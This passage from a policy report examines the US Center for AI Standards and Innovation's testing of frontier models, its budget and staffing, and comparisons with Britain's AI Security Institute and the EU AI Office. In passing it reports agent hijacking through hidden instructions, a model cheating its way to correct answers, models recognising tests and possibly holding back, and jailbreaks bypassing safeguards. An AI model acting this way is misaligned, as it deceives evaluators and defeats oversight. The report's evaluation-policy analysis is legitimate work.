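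NIST has begun to write guidance on these choices. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a draft from August 2026 sets out a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organization's own aims. Until February 22, 2027, NIST is also taking comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model.

Hacking is one of the easier dangers to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. CAISI's CTF-Archive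 has 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

The leading models rank differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of the puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 percent, but on ExploitBench Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. An official who had seen only the puzzle scores might have thought GPT-5.5 was the more dangerous model.

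Evaluators also have to decide how much to keep secret. Anyone can check a public test, but developers can also train their models on it, so CAISI keeps some tests private. One is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. In July 2026, NIST unveiled a related platform, AI Technology Evaluation, which is to use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

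Biology is harder to test. When CAISI asked models a private set of sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But the test measures only whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct, so a confident but useless recipe could score as badly as one that works. To tell them apart, CAISI would need specialists in the relevant field and sometimes a laboratory.

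Building a good test can take much longer than using it. Scale AI's chemistry test appeared twenty months after the company announced its partnership with CAISI. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, and the preliminary results on Kimi K3 came out seven days after that model's release. The 30 days of access in Trump's June order therefore look long enough to run existing tests, but would not be enough to design a test for a danger that nobody had anticipated.

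### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model's score depends heavily on the tools and budget evaluators give it. They put the model inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. They usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. CAISI gives a model up to one million weighted tokens for each CTF-Archive puzzle. The weighting counts tokens the model writes in full and tokens it reads at a much lower rate.

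Small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 to explain its answer, state it exactly and say how confident it was. Without those instructions, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI also says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

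A real attacker could spend months improving a scaffold. Evaluators have to approximate that effort within days or weeks, and IFP notes that they can find the best setup only by experiment. This takes engineers who know how current models behave. It also takes a lot of computing power, because evaluators have to rerun the tasks for each variation.

Testing a model's own security takes similar effort, but the evaluators have to find the best attack on it. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. CAISI tried 31 published attacks, picked the most effective ones on a practice set and measured how often they worked on new cases. None hijacked GLM-5.2. But when an automated system kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them less well than the American models did.

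### Comparing the model with people

A score of 40 percent means little to an official who doesn't know how hard the tasks are for a person. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a human comparison for one test, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

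Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and two of them had finished the attack, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They also listed the test's limitations: the simulated network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure the attack could be completed.

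A company wouldn't use an AI assistant that failed nine times out of ten, but a criminal who can easily try again needs only one success. An average score can hide how reliable an AI agent is, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew CAISI's attention to research on agent reliability.

For biology and chemistry, the most useful study compares novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. It requires volunteers, supervisors and a task that is safe but resembles the dangerous one. It also takes far longer than an automated test, and by the time it ends the developer may have released a better model.

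### Reading the logs

Evaluators can't rely on the score alone, because a model may fail or succeed for the wrong reason. IFP says they must go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it guessed until something worked, or failed only because the question was faulty. When the testing company Irregular examined GLM-5.3, the model reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

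A single type of refusal test can make a model's safeguards look better than they are. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that had an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build working attacks without saying why.

Software can sort the logs and flag suspicious passages, but experienced people have to check them. For a hacking test, they need to know what a legitimate solution looks like. For a weapons test, they may need a security clearance because the log could contain dangerous instructions.

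Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so whether or not it knew the network was fake, but one that fails may have held back. Tests of behavior are affected most, because a model that follows its instructions during an obvious test might not follow them when it thinks nobody is checking. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work or compare the results with records of how people use the model, though most of those records are held only by the developer.

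### Reporting uncertainty

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of CTF-Archive, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so if CAISI had drawn another 285 puzzles of the same kind, the score would probably have fallen between 34 and 45 percent. NIST's guidance distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions in general, and evaluators have to calculate the two differently, according to Executive Gov. Officials usually want to know the general accuracy, since real attackers won't use CAISI's puzzles.

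Error margins of this kind don't cover differences in how evaluators run a test. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 put its ExploitBench score at 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9. The Kimi K3 results, published six days later, listed GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. Readers relying on that standard error would have expected the two scores to be closer.

This work needs a few statisticians and almost no computing power. It also needs someone willing to give a cabinet secretary a range instead of a single figure.

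### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Most of CAISI's evaluations are not public. Those it has published since it was renamed in 2025 mainly assess Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. NIST announced the first in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Despite the halt officials ordered in June 2026, CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and on GLM-5.3 in September. ABC News's November report that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too sweeping.

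On May 1, in the last evaluation before the halt, CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, or the average score where a task allowed partial credit.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
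|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
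| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Because the formula estimates how hard each task is, evaluators can compare models that did not all take the same tests. CAISI fitted it to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, gave the five fields equal weight, and converted the abilities to a scale like the one used for chess ratings.

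DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model about as capable as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of only about two months.

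The eight-month figure depends on which tests are counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It fell well behind on only three benchmarks: CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built two of those, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI says it committed to the full set of tests before seeing results, which should ease suspicion that an American agency chose tests to favor American companies. Its private tests may also be the fairest in the set, because DeepSeek can't have trained on them.

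The hacking result matters most for national security, but it deserves more doubt because it comes from a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32 percent score from a subset of the puzzles. CAISI gave error margins for the scores but not for the eight-month figure, which officials and journalists were most likely to repeat. The evaluation measured only ability and cost. It did not test the model's safeguards, although CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 did.

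Some evidence suggests that politics did not dictate the findings. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost as well as performance. But the 2026 evaluation reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more.

British results also support CAISI's methods. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI thought GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier. The two institutes work together and share some software, so the British results are not a fully independent check.

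Evaluations like these are useful partly because companies have an interest in each other's reputations. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but they could point to CAISI's September assessment, which also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability very highly for an open-weight model.

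### What CAISI can afford

CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 is about $15 million. This includes an appropriation of up to $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. Published comparisons with Britain differ because some leave out the loan. ABC News counts only the appropriation and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer includes the loan and says the British institute has almost six times as much.

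IFP estimates that one CAISI employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and facilities. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people if CAISI bought nothing else, or about 33 after setting aside what IFP allows for other overhead, contracts and computing. Those employees would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, foreign models and standards, as well as the relationships with five developers.

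IFP prices two larger versions of the center. A limited CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. It would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign governments. The White House's request of $27 million for 2027 is close to the cost of this version, though officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out. An equipped CAISI, at $84 million, could do all its tasks under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan.

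The $84 million starts with four groups of tasks. The staff numbers here come from dividing each cost by $350,000.

| Task group | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
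| Total | $52.0 million | about 150 |

Almost three-quarters of this money would go to building and running tests. IFP assigns nearly twice as many people to building tests as to running them, and expects some of the builders to move to other work once the first tests exist. But every model in the DeepSeek evaluation scored at least 90 percent on the three mathematics benchmarks, so CAISI would probably have to keep replacing tests and could move fewer people than IFP expects.

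### Checking the $84 million

IFP adds one support employee for every six to ten technical employees, which raises the total from $52 million to between $57 million and $61 million. It then adds 10 percent for other overhead. Contracts and grants add 10 percent of the resulting subtotal, and computing adds another 8 percent of it. The final total is between $74 million and $79 million, which is $5 million to $10 million less than the published figure.

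The leadership, operations and briefing teams could account for the difference. To reach $84 million under these percentages, CAISI would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four people in the task groups. IFP describes its total as "up to" $84 million, so the gap doesn't discredit the estimate, but it suggests treating the figure as the top of a range.

Some of the assumptions may make the estimate too high, and others may make it too low. IFP gets $350,000 by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's spending on its internal operations. Some of the extra 10 percent for overhead may therefore cover costs that the ratio already includes. IFP also applies one salary to everybody, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. CAISI's costs would rise if it had to employ many more senior researchers.

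IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it put the same share of its government budget into AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the government. The estimate based on tasks and staff is much more useful.

### Whether 8 percent is enough for computing

Under IFP's formula, an equipped CAISI would have between $5 million and $6 million a year for computing. In the DeepSeek evaluation, OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 mini was $4.50 per million output tokens. At that price, a run in which the model used its full token budget on each of the 285 hacking puzzles would cost about $1,300. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens each, would cost at most $4,500.

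A leading model costs more than a small one, but even at ten times the price, those ten attempts would cost $45,000, and CAISI could afford more than a hundred such sets a year. For the kinds of test it had published by autumn 2026, 8 percent looks like enough.

The budget looks less generous for other work. Evaluators trying dozens of scaffolds have to pay for every run. Models already get 100 times as many tokens for a simulated attack as for a single puzzle, and that limit will have to rise as models become able to work for longer. Research on hidden backdoors may require CAISI to train or modify models itself, which can cost far more than using them. IFP calls that research an open problem and says it could use many more staff.

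A fixed share of payroll is a doubtful way to set a computing budget. How much computing CAISI needs depends on how long models can work and how hard it tries to bring out their abilities, and both can grow while staffing stays the same. Developers could give CAISI free use of their models, as Anthropic did for the nonprofit METR, but then the companies being tested would influence how much testing the government could do.

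### What only the government can add

Private companies and nonprofits can do most of the work described so far, but judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct requires classified information. Access to weapons specialists could also improve CAISI's biology test, which grades how detailed an answer is but not whether it would work. IFP expects CAISI to build such tests with the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

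Intelligence agencies can also identify which dangers are worth testing for. If they know that a particular group has the materials for a weapon but lacks one technical skill, evaluators can measure whether a model supplies that skill. Without such information, evaluators have to base their tests on an imagined typical novice. Government cybersecurity staff know how real intruders behave and which protections stop them, so they could add the active defenders that "The Last Ones" lacks. They could also test the AI systems on the government's own classified networks.

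These secret tests require people who understand weapons or intelligence and people who understand AI models, all with security clearances. Outsiders would find the results harder to check than CAISI's work on DeepSeek, where they could at least see the scores and argue about the choice of benchmarks. A second cleared team, perhaps at an Energy Department laboratory, could rerun part of a test to look for mistakes.

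## What Britain and the European Union have built

By the end of March 2026, Britain had more than 100 technical specialists studying and testing advanced AI. Since August 2, the European Union has been able to order developers to give it access to their models. The United States has a smaller team than Britain and, unlike the EU, has no general power to demand access to models. Britain and the EU therefore offer a rough test of what money, staff and legal power can achieve.

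### A startup inside the British government

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Like its American counterpart, it began as an AI Safety Institute, but Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

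UK AISI started with £100 million. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allocates it £240 million within research budgets for the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

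Below the senior leadership, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, almost exactly the maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington. Yet the Star reports that many recruits gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and chairs it, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining.

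Hogarth credits how the government set up the institute, which freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. He told Transformer, in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, that the institute could act like "great startups within government". British technology salaries are also generally lower than American ones, so £145,000 compares better with what a London engineer could earn elsewhere. The salary difference doesn't explain recruits like Davies, who could have worked in California.

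Formally, the institute ranks no higher than CAISI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of a government department, and it has no regulatory power. But its senior staff have had unusually good connections. In spring 2026 Leung was also Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser, and the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation.

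Those connections depend partly on who is in office. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the institute's parent department in July 2026. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", Computer Weekly reported. The institute also changed directors, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left by October. But the government then increased the institute's budget. On November 30 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), so it could apparently still reach the prime minister directly.

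### Six, eight or ten times the money

Published comparisons with CAISI's budget use different British figures, and only some count CAISI's loan. The table converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34 per pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Published comparison | Likely UK figure | CAISI figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026: almost six times | £66 million a year ($89 million) | $15 million, including half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
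| ABC News, November 2026: about eight times | £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year ($81 million) | $10 million, without the loan | 8.1 |
| Federation of American Scientists, mid-2025: roughly ten times | £100 million in start-up funding (about $125 million at the memo's rate) | $10 million | 12.5 |

Neither news outlet shows its calculation, but the figures in the first two rows fit closely. The third row fits less well. The £100 million, which the Federation of American Scientists lists for context, was not a yearly budget. An annual £66 million would make the British budget about nine times CAISI's $10 million, so "roughly one-tenth" may be a rounding of that ratio.

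The Star's article compares £360 million of British government backing with the $10 million that CAISI would receive in 2026. The British sum is almost fifty times as large, but it covers several years, so the comparison overstates the gap in annual spending.

The best estimate is that Britain will spend six times as much as CAISI in 2026, because CAISI can spend the loan as well as its appropriation. The ratio will probably rise. If the new £120 million has to last four years, it will add £30 million a year, and Britain will spend eight to nine times as much as CAISI unless Congress gives CAISI more.

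The budgets also give an incomplete picture of resources. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares them with other researchers. These facilities are most useful for open-weight models and the institute's own experiments, since developers usually run closed models on their own servers. The institute also has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, however, which does not pay for its own testers.

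More money allows more thorough tests. In July 2026 the institute warned that developers and policymakers could underestimate a model's hacking ability if they used low-budget evaluations, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning is plausible, though an institute that wants a larger budget has an interest in making it.

### What Britain got for it

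The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of March 2026, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. These counts do not show a sixfold advantage for the institute, and they give no reason to think that CAISI tests very little. The counts are hard to compare, however, because testers can evaluate the same model several times and an evaluation may take an afternoon or a month.

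In April 2026, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. DSIT also says that Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, has become an international reference point.

The institute examined GPT-5.5's safeguards as well as its abilities. Its testers found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden hacking material for every malicious request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They also had the model attack Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that neither it nor any earlier model defeated. No defenders fought back in this test or in the corporate network test that the institute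 shares with CAISI.

Britain also comes out ahead in Transformer's comparison of credits in system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable don't credit CAISI with finding any flaws. This could mean that the British testers are better, but their team is also more than three times the size of CAISI's and should find more flaws anyway.

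The evidence from other system cards is mixed. The card for an earlier OpenAI model, *GPT-5.5*, has separate sections on hacking tests by CAISI and UK AISI. These sections show that OpenAI was willing to report CAISI's work, but they concern what the model could do, so they don't establish that CAISI found a hole in its safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic names UK AISI as the outside body that tested the model on simulated networks.

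The dates suggest that the halt on CAISI's publications may also explain its absence. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, before the halt, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out in June, just as it was taking effect. Officials who wanted to keep CAISI's results inside the government may also have objected to a company publishing them. Some of CAISI's work with the National Security Agency was probably classified, so a system card could not describe it.

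Developers also decide which outside testers to mention in a system card. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic cites METR tests that supported its own conclusion about automated AI research. Elsewhere the company reported that CAISI had tested Fable's safeguards, and CAISI reportedly helped reject Anthropic's first fix after the June shutdown. So although the cards are good evidence that UK AISI finds flaws, they are poor evidence that CAISI finds none.

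Companies often act on what the British testers find. Davies told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problem and then report back. But they don't have to delay a release. Forkast reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly even though the institute's findings suggested that its jailbreaks might be more serious than those in Fable 5, which the US government had forced off the market. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card rates the danger from hacking "High", one level below the top, and describes the model's safeguards as sufficient. If Forkast is right, the best-funded testers had little influence on OpenAI's decision or Washington's.

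Some British politicians want testing to have more force. Parliamentary transcripts show that Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member of Parliament, complained that the institute's work had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough.

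### Access that Washington could interrupt

UK AISI, like CAISI, depends on voluntary access. It says it sees models before release and has "privileged access" to how companies develop them. But The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. The institute may see some of the companies' methods but not the full training process.

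The voluntary arrangement worked well for a long time. A minister told the House of Lords on June 16, 2026, that the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

That September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) recounts from a Politico report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that the administration had followed this policy "with every new frontier model". But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute had tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American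 organizations after a government review.

The administration reversed the decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The institute's access to Mythos 5.1 depended on a friendly company and a US government that would not object, so more money or better testers could not have guaranteed it.

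The episode also suggests a limit on how far the United States could rely on Britain's testers instead of hiring more of its own. CAISI and UK AISI have agreed to share research and testing, so American officials already benefit from British work. But if those officials insist on reviewing every model before the British see it, they need enough American testers to do so quickly.

### Europe has the powers but fewer specialists

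The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act's rules for developers of these models took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate a developer, order changes or impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

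Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3 percent limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

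The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or until August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

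The office has found it harder to build a technical staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in 2026 that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The figure came in reply to a question, prompted by Mythos, about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. UK AISI, which had no law to enforce, had more than twice as many technical specialists.

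The office was already struggling to hire when the rules took effect in 2025, according to Transformer, and had lost at least two people to UK AISI that year. It had €46.5 million, less than half of the British institute's initial funding. Even a total staff of 160 might be too small, according to the article. In 2026 the office was still 20 short of that. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. The Commission was expanding its staff as enforcement began in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

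After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Britain tested the model within days, though it had no law requiring access. The EU had rules in force, but the office could not yet enforce them, so the EU had to rely on voluntary access. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which assists the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August.

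Even now the law may not cover every model that worries European officials. The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, and Anthropic at first made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organizations. A developer could avoid a European inspection, at least for a while, by not releasing a model in the EU.

By early December the office had held its enforcement powers for four months, too short a time to judge how well it would use them. It can demand access to a model, but its specialists still have to work out which tests to run and whether a developer's answer is adequate. If a developer contests a fine, it will know far more about the model than those specialists do.

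The EU can also use other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after sexualized images made with Grok appeared on the platform. That law let the Commission act on a harm that British testing had not prevented, but only after people had made the images.

### What the United States could copy

Britain's institute has more money, more staff and better connections than CAISI, so comparing the two can't show which advantage matters most. The case for copying the institute is strongest on recruitment. It hired people from frontier developers at salaries that American pay law already allows CAISI to offer, and special hiring authorities could give CAISI some of the institute's freedom from ordinary hiring procedures.

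American nationality rules would be harder to work around. US agencies can rarely hire foreigners for permanent jobs, whereas Britain put an American in charge of attacking models' safeguards. CAISI would therefore recruit from a narrower pool, though many of the best candidates already live in the United States. These candidates also have better-paid offers nearby, and after the dismissals of 2025 they have more reason to doubt that a federal job will last.

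Britain can promise steadier funding than the United States. A government with a majority in Parliament can set a four-year budget and expect to keep to it. CAISI normally has to wait for Congress to appropriate money each year, and the president's party may not control both chambers. Borrowing a researcher for two years does not replace steady funding when CAISI wants to offer a long-term job.

The British institute's connections to government would be harder for the United States to copy. The closest American equivalent to Leung's position in spring 2026 would be a CAISI official who also advised the president. Moving CAISI's leaders to the White House might bring them closer to that influence. But several agencies and advisers compete to shape American AI policy, and a British prime minister can settle such disputes more easily than a CAISI official could win one. The British institute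 also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, not with the public.

Britain also has not solved the problem of divided loyalties. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest. The United States would need stricter rules than Britain's if it recruited more officials from AI companies.

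Most frontier developers are American companies, which gives the United States an advantage that neither Britain nor the EU can copy. Congress could require these companies to provide a model for testing before anyone outside the company used it. A developer could not avoid this requirement by launching in another country first, and no foreign government could easily block the test. Europe's experience suggests that the government should hire the testers before such a law takes effect.

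## What the proposals for catching up would change

Britain paid for testers without giving them legal power, and the EU did roughly the reverse. Most American proposals would give CAISI more money, more staff or a more secure place in government, but few would require anyone to act on what its testers find.

| Proposal | Shortage it mainly addresses | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
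| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal standing | Developers could still refuse tests |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Money and authority | Developers could reject their auditors' advice |
| President's 2027 budget request | Money and staff | Other officials could still ignore CAISI |
| EPIC Act | Money | Donors might include the companies under test |
| National AI Laboratory | Staff | The experts would work for a contractor |
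| National center ("CAISI+") | Influence with the president | The president could disregard a warning |
| Move to Energy, State or Defense | Expertise or influence, depending on the department | Each department has conflicting aims of its own |

### A law for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's duties into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer rewrite them. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

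Under the U.S. House draft of June 16, the center would test frontier models from the United States and from adversary countries for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It would also study how someone could steal, tamper with or jailbreak a model, and compare American and foreign progress. CAISI already does much of this, and it would still need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

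The provisions on CAISI's place in government would change more. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and decide whether to publish an evaluation. That would give a director legal grounds to resist a halt like the one of June 2026. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill offers no protection against dismissal. CAISI would also need a company's consent to publish anything the company supplied.

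Representative Obernolte's bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, about $290,000 in 2025. That is over $60,000 more than the government's senior technical posts paid that year, but far less than industry offers. Fifteen people could lead most of the testing at a center of CAISI's size, but not at the much larger one IFP has in mind. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear.

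The bill would also allow, but not require, the secretary to study whether CAISI should become its own agency or join another agency within the Commerce Department. The study could recommend new powers and a different budget, but a secretary content with the present arrangement could choose not to do it. The whole law would expire after five years.

### Why the ceiling stayed at $20 million

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Obernolte and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, both thought this was too low. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he also withdrew.

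He told the committee that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, and that he expected a better estimate before the bill reached the House floor. Babin promised to work on the number but wanted an authorization that would "not undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported. He may have been thinking of his party's leaders, who in recent Congresses have discouraged bills that authorize new spending without an equal cut elsewhere. The committee put off a larger sum so that the bill could advance.

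The $20 million ceiling could hold down CAISI's budget later, because House rules let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorization. House leaders often waive the rule, but the ceiling would still give opponents of a larger budget a procedural objection and a figure to cite.

CAISI has received money without its own authorization, so no such ceiling applies to it now. The bill is meant to strengthen the center but could make it harder to fund, because the president's 2027 request would exceed the new limit by at least $7 million if Congress passed the bill unamended.

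### Leaving NIST

The draft Great American AI Act, from the same month, would authorize $100 million a year and move CAISI out of NIST.

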